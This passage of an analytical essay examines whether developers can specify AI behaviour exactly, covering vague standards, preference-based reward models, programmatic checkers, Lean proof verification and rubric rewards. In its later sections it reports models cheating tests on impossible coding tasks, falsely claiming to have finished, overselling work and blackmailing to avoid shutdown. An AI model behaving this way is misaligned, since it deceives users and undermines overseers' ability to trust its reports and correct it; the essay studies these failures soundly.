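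Dobbe and colleagues take the phrase "hard choices" from the philosopher Ruth Chang. She calls two options "on a par" if they matter about equally but differ so much in kind that neither is better and they are not equal. A short summary that anyone will read and a longer one that covers every finding may be on a par.

The three summaries support their argument. A developer could never learn whether C belongs in the comparison by asking the same raters more questions about A, B and C, yet whether C is included determines which of A and B comes out ahead. The developer has to make that choice, and a score with two decimal places can easily hide it.

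Their account of why people favour particular kinds of feedback is less convincing. They associate epistemicism with learning from preferences because both assume there is an answer to find. But the fitted reward reproduces the split among raters whatever causes it, so a developer can train on preferences without believing in hidden lines. They also say that more information may help to reveal where a line is, which Williamson's version of epistemicism denies. The main argument doesn't depend on this association, because indeterminacy would be a problem for developers whatever they believed about vagueness.

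One reply is that mathematics can also represent the absence of an answer. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, agrees that systems making high-stakes decisions should not rank every outcome on a single scale. Eckersley proposes that an objective could instead be a partial order, which ranks some pairs and leaves others open, or could express confidence, such as 70 per cent that A is better and 30 per cent that B is. Eckersley complains that existing systems treat a hesitating rater as either uninformative or indifferent, when the rater may be "torn" between aims that cannot be traded off. The 2017 experiments of Christiano and colleagues treated hesitating raters this way. In Eckersley's view, learning an objective from people does not avoid the problem if the result is still a complete ranking.

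Eckersley also proves that when people's principles imply a cycle of any length, a partial order must leave at least two of its comparisons open. Suppose the principles imply that X is better than Y, Y is better than Z, and Z is better than X. No ranking can satisfy all three. Leaving only the last comparison open doesn't work, because the first two already imply that X is better than Z. Raters can produce a cycle too, even if each of them is consistent. If a third of them rank three summaries A > B > C, a third B > C > A, and a third C > A > B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The ordinary fit gives all three summaries the same score and predicts an even split on every pair.

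Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a practical version of the reply. Their reward model gives each output a range of scores instead of one. The range need not narrow as data accumulates, because it represents differences in how people judge, not a shortage of verdicts. They tested the method on a dataset in which raters had judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without giving the reward model labels to distinguish the two. In one version of the method, the outputs themselves accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in scores when the model trained only on helpfulness verdicts, 77 per cent when it trained only on harmlessness verdicts, and 53 per cent when it trained on both. So a formal model can be used to detect that a dataset mixes two standards, which one might not expect from reading Dobbe and colleagues.

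To use this, the researchers still had to decide how to score each output. They chose the bottom 1 per cent of its range, so that an answer had to look acceptable on both standards. On prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer to the safe one 25 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for the better of their two cautious versions. The result is a good reason to be cautious if avoiding harm matters more than helping in every case, but the researchers had to supply that priority themselves.

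Eckersley runs into the same limit. A system facing an open comparison could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random or look for a clearly better option, and Eckersley finds none of these ideal. A partial order also needs a sharp boundary between the comparisons it settles and those it leaves open, and "70 per cent" is as exact a number as the one it replaces. So formal methods can show developers where a standard stops providing an answer, and sometimes how much it must leave undecided, but they don't determine what a system should do in those cases. This is enough to support Dobbe and colleagues' claim that formalism alone can't resolve the vagueness.

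Deliberation may not specify behaviour exactly either. If one group settles on 300 words as the limit for a concise summary, another could settle on 400 with equally good reasons. In *TASTE*, discussion alone did not bring separate pairs of researchers closer together.

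## Tasks with checkable answers

A program can check an answer to 17 × 24 by comparing it with 408, so the result doesn't depend on who the raters would have been or what other answers they would have seen. Developers can sometimes specify behaviour exactly even when people judge it, because people sometimes judge by an exact standard. A program can also check the wrong thing, and then its check doesn't specify the behaviour developers want.

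### Rewards of 1 and 0

A checker usually gives a reward of 1 if an output passes and 0 if it fails. If a policy gets a problem right with probability p, its average reward on that problem is p, so a higher average reward means only that a higher share of outputs pass. A reward model's scores can't be read this way because their zero is arbitrary and they have no pass mark.

Suppose a policy attempts 17 × 24 ten times and gets 408 six times, so its average reward is 0.6. A common training method compares each attempt with that average. It makes the six correct attempts more likely because they are 0.4 above the average, and the four wrong ones less likely because they are 0.6 below it. If all ten attempts are correct, or all ten are wrong, none of them differs from the average and the policy learns nothing from them. The most useful problems are therefore those that the policy solves some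 of the time.

Checkers can make mistakes. Suppose that one rejects correct answers with probability a and accepts wrong ones with probability b, at random. The average reward is then

(1 − a)p + b(1 − p) = b + (1 − a − b)p

If a grader randomly marks 10% of correct answers wrong and 5% of wrong answers correct, a policy that answers correctly with probability p is marked correct with probability 0.05 + 0.85p. This still rises with p, so random mistakes weaken the signal, but the best policy is still to always answer correctly. Consistent mistakes change which policy is best. If the answer key misprints a product of 408 as 398, a policy earns full marks by always answering 398 and nothing by answering 408.

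### What makes a task easy to check

The AI researcher Jason Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025) that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku can take a long time to solve, but anyone can check a solution quickly. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Some claims are harder to check than to make. For example, the claim that people should eat only bison and broccoli would take years to test. Preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes a competition maths problem trivial to mark, and a good set of test cases does the same for many programming problems.

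The Jacobian conjecture is an extreme example. It states that a certain kind of polynomial map always has a polynomial inverse. In its general form, it stood from 1939 until Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude Fable 5 model to find a counterexample in more than two dimensions. The formula was short enough for a social media post, according to SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* (2026). The counterexample was hard to find, but confirming it takes only a calculation showing that the map meets the conjecture's condition and sends two different points to the same place.

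Wei lists five properties that make it easier to train AI on a task:

1. Everyone agrees what good solutions are, which Wei calls objective truth.
2. Checking a solution takes no more than a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. The result of the check closely follows the quality of the solution.
5. It is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

Multiplying 17 by 24 has the first four properties but not the fifth, because a checker that gives only 1 or 0 gives 407 and 12 the same score. Wei proposes averaging the rewards over many problems. This produces a finer score for the policy, such as 83 per cent, but still doesn't rank two wrong answers to the same problem.

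Wei concludes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and calls this "verifier's law". The main evidence is that most benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. But Wei says that benchmarks without the first four properties that make a task verifiable would struggle to become popular. This leaves few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison, so success on the popular ones can't show how much ease of checking matters. *Benchmarking Real Work*, a post on LessWrong, similarly criticises tests of AI ability in general. It reports that models seem to do worse when people grade the work by hand, but describes the evidence as anecdotal.

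The law is still plausible, since training needs many reliable rewards. But it concerns how well training works, not whether the standard is exact. Only Wei's first property concerns the standard, and that property is about agreement, which does not guarantee correctness.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Alignment researchers often divide tasks into crisp and fuzzy ones. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) described fuzzy tasks as ones that "might not have one crisp, correct answer". Examples included judging which of two chatbot answers is better or less offensive, whether a statement is true, and whether anyone came to harm during a long series of actions by an AI agent. For other tasks, researchers can run a piece of code and see what happens.

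In the same talk, Leike said that the ground truth for fuzzy tasks is "out there somewhere", although researchers usually have no access to it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that there may be no correct answer. The examples seem to differ on this point. A statement about history is usually true or false even if the records that would settle it have burned, but two jokes may be about equally offensive, in which case no record would settle which is worse.

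Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, take up Leike's terms. They work at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, and are concerned with plans to have AI systems carry out safety research. They give three definitions:

- Crisp tasks have clear criteria. Success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the answers, as when someone proves a mathematical result.
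- Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria. It is harder to say what makes an output good, and reasonable experts may disagree, as they might about the implications of a research paper.
- Hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks also lack clear criteria, and human judgement about them is systematically flawed.

Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. People find it hard to say exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but they can nearly always tell whether there is a bus in it.

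These definitions are useful for deciding how much to trust human feedback, which is what Bowkis and colleagues want them for. They are less useful for deciding whether a standard is exact, because a task counts as "crisp" only if it has clear criteria, a way of checking and agreement among experts.

Human judgement can be systematically wrong only where there is a correct answer. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, a substance that most nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves. Later experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led physicists to drop the idea. Whether the aether existed had a definite answer even while most physicists got it wrong. Bowkis and colleagues also propose studying tasks that experts can judge easily and other people can't. If an expert can easily judge a case that someone else can't, the difficulty came from that person's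 lack of knowledge, not from the standard.

*Benchmarking Real Work* defines a task as fuzzy to the degree that it is hard to evaluate, either because the goal is unclear or because it is hard to check whether someone has achieved a clear goal. Better tools could make checking easier but would do little to clarify the goal.

In a later essay, *Alignment is not solved*, Leike wrote that his team at Anthropic had concentrated on hard fuzzy tasks for much of 2025 without making much progress. They didn't know why, but their best guess was that extra reasoning doesn't help on the fuzzy tasks for which they had reference answers. It might help on others, but without reference answers the team couldn't measure the improvement.

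### An argument in three premises

The natural conclusion about checkable tasks depends on an argument like this:

1. If a program can check the outputs of a task, the task has an exact standard.
2. If people have to rate the outputs, the task has no exact standard.
3. Developers can specify behaviour on a task exactly if and only if the task has an exact standard.
4. Therefore developers can specify behaviour exactly on checkable tasks and not on human-rated ones.

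The argument is valid, but each premise has problems. For the first two, it helps to take the exactness of the aim separately from the way a verdict comes about. There are four combinations:

| Task | Is the aim exact? | What gives the verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| Win a game of chess | Yes | A program |
| Write a proof for a referee to read | Yes | A person |
| Stay under 300 words, as a way of being concise | No | A program |
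| Get the tone of a letter of apology right | No | A person |

The argument covers only the kinds of task in the first and last rows. The rules of chess define checkmate, and a program can confirm it by trying every legal reply. Some apology letters are plainly too cold and others plainly grovel, but one reader would send a letter in between that another would soften, and the idea of a suitable apology doesn't settle who is right. If every task were like one of these two, the first two premises would be true.

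### People judging by exact standards

The second premise fails for mathematical proofs. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. A journal appointed twelve referees. After four years they said they were 99 per cent certain that the proof was correct, according to *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta* (2026), an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka. Hales then began a project to check the proof by computer, which ran from 2003 to 2014.

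The referees' remaining 1 per cent of doubt was about whether they had missed a mistake. Nobody thought the proof might be 99 per cent valid, or valid in some senses of the word but not others. The standard of validity stayed the same when a computer took over the checking.

Experts can also be confidently wrong even when the standard is exact. The famous mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner published or announced proofs of the Jacobian conjecture in the twentieth century. Other mathematicians found subtle errors in both proofs, and the counterexample has since shown that the general conjecture is false.

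Leike described an experiment in which OpenAI researchers asked people to judge whether a model's solutions to programming tasks were correct, without running the code or writing tests. Some of these people had help from a second model, which the researchers had trained to point out bugs. The helped group did better on average, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The researchers could measure how well people judged only because the tasks came with test cases, which gave them an answer to compare with. Banning people from running the code made the task human-rated, but it did not change which programs worked.

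Human rating is some evidence that a standard is inexact, because developers mostly ask people to rate things for which they have no checker, and many of these, like the tone of a letter, have inexact standards. But a single output often has to meet both exact and inexact standards. A summary of a company's annual report might be a borderline case of "concise" and also give a profit figure that is clearly wrong.

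Some comparisons also have a right answer even though the standard behind them is inexact. Leike suggests creating such comparisons by taking a response and introducing a flaw. The altered version is very probably worse, so nobody needs to know how good the original was. For example, a summary with an invented finding inserted is worse than the original on any reasonable understanding of "good". Leike warns that the choice of flaws matters a lot, and that it is difficult to make them look like naturally occurring mistakes. The method also works only for clear cases. If someone added one harmless word to a 400-word summary, nobody could say which version was worse.

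### Programs that check the wrong thing

A program that marks every possible output "pass" or "fail" applies an exact rule, so the first premise is true in that sense. But that rule is the task's standard only if the program accepts exactly the outputs the developers wanted.

A 300-word limit is a poor substitute for "concise", because 300 words of gibberish would meet it while an excellent 301-word summary would not. The limit is also inexact until someone decides how to count words, since people disagree about whether "state-of-the-art" is one word or four. A program settles this with a rule, such as counting the gaps between words, though nobody thinks the rule shows what a word really is. Developers may still have good reasons to replace an inexact aim with an exact rule like this one, but the aim itself remains inexact.

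Test suites have the same weakness in a less obvious form. If a user asks for a program to sort names alphabetically and the developers check it on ten lists, a program that only stores those ten sorted lists will pass every test but can't sort any other list. The ten tests fit both "sorts names" and "sorts these ten lists", much as a person's past sums fit both "plus" and "quus". Adding more tests would never rule out every such program.

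Tests can also reject programs that work. Suppose a user asks for a program that sorts names alphabetically but doesn't say which language's order to use. Swedish order puts Ångström after Zola, while English order usually puts it among the As. If the person who wrote the test assumed English order, the test fails a program that a Swedish user would consider correct. Training on such tests teaches a policy to guess what test writers usually assume, which may not be what users want.

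Even proof checkers can accept proofs they should reject. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check every step, using a small part of Lean called the kernel. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar, a specialist in formal verification, published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The proof purported to show that some number never reaches 1, without identifying one.

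Kumar then noticed that the same method could make Lean accept a plainly false statement. According to *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the kernel was skipping part of a check on a certain kind of nested definition. The Lean team released a corrected version the day the bug was reported to them. Until then, "the kernel accepts it" and "it is a valid proof" were different standards, though both were exact and they gave the same answers for ordinary proofs. Rewarding a policy for proofs that the kernel accepts would not have favoured valid proofs over invalid ones that the kernel also accepted.

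### Checking 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and bears on how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (2026) points out that this is far more than anyone could digest, so appointing referees was not an option.

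The next day, the community that maintains Lean and its shared library of mathematics, Mathlib, certified the proof. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes through four requirements, which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out eight days before the release:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct.
2. The code compiles without errors.
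3. The theorem that the code proves is the one in the formal statement.
4. The proof is valid and does not exploit a fault in Lean.

Computers could do nearly all the work for the last three. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem matched the statement. For validity, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records the results of several checkers run at MIT. All 175,187 files compiled, and the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. A checker called nanoda, written independently in another programming language, accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes. Another, con-leche, took just over three minutes. According to the certificate, con-leche comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it can't accept a false proof. Using several independent checkers is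 a good defence against bugs like the one in July, because different programmers are unlikely to make the same mistake.

Sutherland's log also has some entries that are neither passes nor failures. Older versions of two checkers, including con-leche, declined to judge the proof because they did not support one type of definition in it. A third ran out of its permitted steps on five files, then accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. A real checker can therefore give a third result, somewhat like the "cannot compare" button in the 2017 experiments. But these results came from limits in the programs, not from borderline cases of a valid proof, and better programs or more steps resolved them.

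Buzzard's first requirement is different because people have to meet it. In Mathlib, the hypothesis is a one-line statement that, for every complex number s, if the zeta function is 0 at s, s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is ½. The second condition excludes the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, because the hypothesis is only about the other zeros. The last condition excludes 1, where the zeta function has no value but Mathlib supplies one by convention, because Lean requires a function to return something for every input.

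A small error in the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis could have made it trivial. Suppose the condition excluding values of the form s = −2(n + 1) had let n be any complex number instead of any natural number. Every s equals −2(n + 1) for some complex n, so the condition would have excluded every s and made the statement vacuously true. A checker would correctly accept a very short proof of that statement, but the proof would not establish the Riemann hypothesis.

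People sometimes misunderstand what their Lean code expresses. In the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive, someone who had posted an attempted Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis admitted misunderstanding how Lean handles restrictions on a function's inputs. The poster said that a rebuilt version compiled cleanly and proved the hypothesis as a lemma, "not just a def". A definition only sets the meaning of a phrase, so a file can define the Riemann hypothesis and compile without proving anything about it.

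There are good reasons to trust the Lean statement that Alpöge proved. It was already in Mathlib, Alpöge didn't write it, and experts in both Lean and number theory had examined it. Mathlib also uses the same definition of the zeta function to prove that its value at 2 is π²/6, a result known since the eighteenth century, which would be a strange coincidence if the definition were wrong. But people still have to weigh these reasons. No program can check that the Lean statement matches what mathematicians have meant since 1859, because that meaning isn't written in Lean, and people would have to check any translation.

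The proof belongs in two rows of the table because a program judged the proof and people judged the statement, both by an exact standard. It is also close to the best case for checking by machine, since the hypothesis is one sentence in a subject where every term already had a precise definition. A user who wants "a program that handles refunds fairly" would need a much longer formal statement. The experts examining it would have to check for mistranslation and also decide what "fairly" requires in cases the user had never considered.

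### What the checker never looks at

The first half of the third premise, that developers can't specify behaviour exactly without an exact standard, seems right. They can always assign an exact reward to a borderline summary, but that doesn't show whether anyone wanted the summary.

An exact standard specifies behaviour exactly only if it covers everything the system does, and a checker typically looks only at the final answer. If the correct answer is 408, a policy receives a reward of 1 whether it writes just "408", a page of clear working ending in 408, or a page of nonsense ending in 408. If the developers prefer one of these responses, the reward doesn't reflect that preference.

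Leike described an experiment in which OpenAI researchers trained models on school-level maths problems and then asked people to judge within 45 seconds whether a solution was right. When training rewarded only correct answers, people became less accurate at judging the solutions as training went on. The answers were no worse, but the explanations had become harder to follow, which the training did not penalise.

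The researchers then tried a different arrangement with three models. One wrote correct solutions, another wrote wrong solutions that were meant to look correct, and a small third model tried to tell them apart. Training rewarded the two writers for convincing the small model. People became faster and more accurate at checking solutions, although they had taken no part in the training. But the model that wrote correct solutions was much less accurate than it could have been if trained on correctness alone. Leike suggests letting it work in private and then write out a readable solution, which the researchers had not tried. The problems were easy and the models were small by present standards. The result is still good evidence that training for correctness does not by itself make solutions readable, since the researchers had to add a separate reward for readability.

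A checker also leaves open how a system passes. Bowkis and colleagues collect figures from reports that AI companies published in April 2026 about their own models. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. One figure counts attempts to cheat and the other counts false claims, so they don't show which model was more honest. Rates on ordinary tasks, where honest work can succeed, should be much lower. On an impossible task, an honest attempt always earns 0, and the only way to earn 1 is to make the tests pass without doing the work. If such tasks slip into training, the checker rewards any cheating that succeeds.

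In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt complains of conduct other than cheating, saying that AI systems oversell their work, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. In Greenblatt's experience, this happens mostly on larger and more difficult tasks, and on those that are hard to check with a program. This is one person's impression, though Greenblatt uses these systems heavily for research. It suggests that developers can't rely on good conduct spreading from the tasks they check to the ones they don't.

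Leike is more optimistic. *Alignment is not solved* acknowledges that Claude Sonnet 3.7, from early 2025, "loves hacking test cases", but argues that later models behaved much better and that simple measures were enough to achieve this. To stop behaviour such as blackmailing people to avoid a shutdown, Anthropic used additional examples, new training prompts and synthetic data for reward models, which Leike says worked very well. None of these measures came from a checker with an answer key, however, so the improvement relied on the kind of judgement about good behaviour that checkable tasks were supposed to make unnecessary.

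The same limit applies even to a proof as thoroughly checked as Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes his written remark that he was presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". At the end of its certificate, the Lean community looks forward to work that will explain the proof's new ideas. Mathematicians generally want a proof to help them understand why a theorem is true. Proofs vary in how well they do this, but Lean accepts a correct proof whether or not it is illuminating.

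Developers can respond by checking that the policy left the test files alone, kept its answer within a length limit and listed the commands it ran. Each check is exact and prevents one kind of bad conduct. A rule such as "tell the user about any problem they would want to know about" is harder to check. A program can detect that the system failed to mention a crash, but whether a user would want to hear about a slightly slow function, or a warning message that probably doesn't matter, depends on the user. Some cases will be borderline.

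## Replacing an inexact standard with an exact one

Developers can remove borderline cases like these by changing the requirement. Instead of asking a coding system to mention any problem the user would want to know about, they could ask it to report every warning message and every function that takes longer than two seconds to run. A program can check whether the system has done this. But a user may ignore most warnings and care a great deal about something else, so it is unclear how much of the original aim the new requirement preserves. Philosophers debated this kind of replacement long before chatbots existed.

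### Carnap's method

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called it explication. In a 1950 definition that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, the task is to turn a "more or less inexact concept" into an exact one. The new concept takes over for some purpose, and people can go on using the old one elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* lists four criteria for a good replacement, each of which is a matter of degree:

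- Similarity: people can use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one.
- Exactness: explicit rules govern its use.
- Fruitfulness: it helps people to state general laws or prove theorems.
- Simplicity: if several concepts do equally well on the other criteria, the simplest is best.

Pinder (2018) explains in *On Strawson's critique of explication as a method in philosophy* that one of Carnap's examples is the step from "warmer" to "temperature". Things that feel warmer usually have a higher temperature, thermometers supply exact rules, and temperature, unlike "warmer", appears in simple laws about gases.

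An explication can overrule a concept's clear cases, whereas a precisification has to leave them unchanged. Biologists reclassified whales, which people once counted as fish, because the new grouping was more useful for research. When astronomers found Eris, an icy object more massive than Pluto, it was unclear whether it was a tenth planet. They wrote a definition that excluded both Eris and Pluto. Carnap held that one replacement can serve a given purpose better than another, but that none is the correct one.

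### "Concise" as "under 100 words"

Suppose a developer replaces "concise" with "under 100 words". The rule is exact once the developer has settled how to count words, and it could hardly be simpler. It is also fruitful in a modest way. No scientific law mentions it, but a program can apply it to a million summaries and show which of two systems breaks it more often. Similarity is the weak point, because the rule and ordinary judgment disagree in both directions:

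| Summary | Ordinary judgment | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 95 words that state the same finding three times | Long-winded | Concise |
| 90 words about a 60-word memo | Long-winded | Concise |
| 60 words of greeting, then 30 words about the report | Long-winded | Concise |
| 100 words covering every main point of a 10,000-word report | Concise | Not concise |
| 140 words about a million-word public inquiry | Concise | Not concise |
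| 98 words, to which the writer adds "5 December 2026" | Concise | Not concise |

The developer could try allowing 5 per cent of the report's length instead. That permits a generous 500 words for the 10,000-word report, but only 3 words for the memo and 50,000 for the inquiry. A minimum and a maximum would fix those two cases, and a ban on repetition would fix the first row of the table, if someone could say exactly what counts as repetition. Each change brings the rule closer to "concise" but makes it more complicated, and people will still write summaries the developer has not anticipated.

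### Whether this changes the subject

In 1963 P. F. Strawson objected that explication cannot solve philosophical problems about everyday concepts. He compared it to handing a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart, and said it serves "to change the subject". A developer does something similar if they respond to a complaint about rambling summaries by pointing out that each has fewer than 100 words.

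Pinder thinks critics usually oversimplify this objection, and reconstructs it using the example of a plate that feels warm to one person and cold to another. Neither person seems mistaken, which can seem to imply that the plate is neither warm nor cold. The puzzle disappears if we talk about temperature instead, because a thermometer will show that at least one of them has misjudged it. But we still don't know why the original reasoning was so persuasive.

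The rule also defeats the sorites argument about summaries. Under it, a 99-word summary is concise and a 100-word one is not, so the premise that adding a word never makes a difference is false. This resolves the paradox only for the new concept. It doesn't explain how people can use the ordinary word "concise" without a boundary.

Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, which is useful for many purposes but too crude for some. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices uses a microtome, a precision cutting instrument, and nobody accuses the bacteriologist of dodging the question of how to use a pocketknife. The philosopher Patrick Maher pointed out that this is because the bacteriologist's problem was never about the pocketknife, whereas Strawson's philosopher wants to understand ordinary language itself. Carnap also thought that many philosophical puzzles arise only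 because ordinary language is loose, so nothing is lost if they vanish.

Pinder concludes that explication is harmless when people have no particular interest in the old concept. The astronomers wanted a sensible classification of objects in space, not an account of what people had meant by "planet". Some developers are in the same position. If their summaries have to fit on a phone screen, they always wanted a certain length, and "concise" was a loose way of asking for it. But a developer who wants to give users what they ask for does have an interest in the old concept, because the users chose the word "concise".

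Strawson also thought that replacements close to the original concept can help, but that most of the help comes from explaining where the two concepts agree and differ, which requires a grasp of the original. The table above needs a column for ordinary judgment, and nobody could fill it in by counting words. A developer who adopts a word limit therefore still needs people who can tell whether a summary is concise, if only to notice when the limit stops being a good guide.

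### The strike zone

Baseball recently replaced an inexact standard with an exact one for its strike zone, the area a pitch must pass through for the umpire to call a strike when the batter does not swing. Until 2025, the zone depended on how the batter was standing at the time of the pitch, according to Baseball Savant (2026), the major leagues' statistics site. Since the 2026 season, it has been a flat rectangle above the middle of home plate, as wide as the plate (17 inches). Major League Baseball defines it as reaching from 27 to 53.5 per cent of the batter's height, which is 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground for a six-foot batter.

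Umpires still call the pitches, but the batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge a call, and cameras then settle it. UmpScorecards' *Automated Balls and Strikes* describes how this changed a website that grades umpires. The site used to penalise only near-certain errors, because the strike zone it used was not necessarily the real one. It now uses the official rectangle.

Finding a rectangle that people would accept took years of trials. The rule book describes a three-dimensional box, but when the league tested one, curving pitches that only nicked its edges became strikes. *Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System* (2026), a guide from the league, says that slow curveballs could clip a zone at the front of the plate and land in the dirt, and that "no one who watches baseball would agree" those were strikes. In 2022 and 2023 the top of the zone was at 51 per cent of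 the batter's height. Newsday reports that officials raised it after pitchers complained, adding almost two inches for a six-foot batter.

The written strike zone was already fairly definite, yet cameras that followed it closely made unacceptable calls. Umpires had been calling a rounder zone that favoured pitchers somewhat more, and players had come to see those calls as normal. Much of the standard was in the umpires' habits rather than the rule book, so the league had to draw on those habits to write a good exact rule.

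In the first season, cameras overturned 5,686 of 10,557 challenged calls, or 54 per cent, according to KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*. Players challenge only the calls they doubt, and Newsday puts umpires' accuracy over all pitches at roughly 94 per cent. The league had also tried having cameras call every pitch in the minor leagues, but walks increased and games slowed. In a 2023 survey of players and coaches in the top minor league, 16 per cent preferred that system and 60 per cent preferred challenges.

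Some pitches that used to be strikes are now balls, so Strawson could say that baseball changed the subject. Few people mind, because the rules define a strike, and the league can change the rules as long as it tells everyone first. No one has that authority over the word "concise". A developer can define it for one product, but a user who has not read the definition will still use the word in its ordinary sense.

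### Looking for a crisp concept nearby

In a 2023 forum post, *Fundamentally Fuzzy Concepts Can't Have Crisp Definitions*, the AI researcher Vojtěch Kovařík suggested that some concepts may have no good exact replacement, though he marked the post as low in confidence. For his main example, cooperation, he imagines that somebody first used the word for a practice that helped people get along, and that others extended it to similar practices, one analogy at a time. If so, the concept's boundary reflects many historical accidents, and any definition that matches it must be complicated enough to reproduce them.

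Simple definitions of cooperation seem to fail. If cooperation means acting to maximise joint welfare, two people who never meet can cooperate. If they must also interact, the definition still covers a rich person who is forced to share their wealth. Kovařík ranks concepts by how crisp they are, with prime numbers at the top, human values near the bottom, and cooperation, intelligence and fairness in between. He recommends defining a concept exactly for a particular setting, and checking the definition again before using it in a new one.

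This argument is about complexity, not inexactness. The results of a million coin tosses have no short description, but a list of them is exact. So even if Kovařík is right about how the word developed, it follows only that cooperation has no short exact definition. A reward model with a pass mark would be an exact definition with millions or billions of parameters, and it might trace a complicated boundary quite well. But it would still have to classify cases that people's use of the word had left open.

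One reader replied that people should look for a crisp concept near the fuzzy one, not for a crisp definition of the fuzzy one. Mathematicians once used "function" and "polyhedron" loosely and ran into trouble. They found new concepts that worked better, rather than discovering what the words had really meant. This is close to Carnap's view. Another reader added that several good concepts may be available. There are fewer even numbers than whole numbers if a part must be smaller than the whole, but equally many if sets that can be paired off one to one have the same size. Both ideas are precise and useful, and nobody expects either to be the true meaning of "as many".

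A third reader was less hopeful about psychology and society, where an exact concept may simplify too much, perhaps with catastrophic results. Kovařík largely accepted looking for an exact concept close to the original, as long as people remember that the two are different. He thinks some game theorists have forgotten this. They are so used to Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, that they would betray an exact copy of themselves even though the copy would then betray them too.

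### Scoring by rubric

Rubrics follow something like Kovařík's advice. Instead of defining a good answer once and for all, developers write a separate list of criteria for each prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained language models this way on medical and scientific questions:

1. A strong language model reads a question and a reference answer and writes between 7 and 20 criteria. It labels each one "essential", "important", "optional" or "pitfall".
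2. The researchers turn the labels into weights: 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.
3. The policy writes 16 answers to the question.
4. Another language model, the judge, decides for each answer whether it meets each criterion.
5. The reward is the total weight of the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the total weight of all of them.

Checking 17 × 24 is a special case, with the single criterion "the answer is 408" and a weight of 1.

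The researchers compared this with training in which the judge simply gave each answer a mark from 1 to 10. The best rubric method scored up to 31 per cent higher on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and 7 per cent higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The smaller gain is more convincing because GPQA-Diamond has an answer key. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the HealthBench evaluation, so some of the 31 per cent may come from learning to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini rates highly.

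Two results count against the idea that exactness produced the gains. The policy did worse with one fixed list for every prompt, including criteria such as "response is concise", than with criteria written for each question. The best method also didn't use the weighted sum. Instead, the judge read the rubric and gave an overall mark from 1 to 10, using its own weighting of the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weights as easier to interpret but sometimes brittle.

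### How close a rubric can get

To measure how much a rubric loses, researchers need a task that also has an exact standard. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) used instructions that a program can check, such as length limits and required keywords, but trained the policy on checklists that one language model wrote and another scored. This training raised the policy's score on IFEval, a test of such instructions, from 73.9 to 85.0, while training on the exact rules raised it to 88.9.

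They also looked for the source of the gap, using results from an earlier point in training. The policy trained on checklists had reached 84.0 by then. With the true requirements as the checklist and the same judge, the score was 86.6, and with the exact rules it was 87.2. So about four-fifths of the loss came from writing the wrong criteria and a fifth from misjudging whether answers met them. With a smaller judge, misjudging accounted for a little over a quarter. The language model failed to write down all the requirements properly even though they had exact boundaries, so it would presumably do worse with a vaguer requirement such as "suitable tone".

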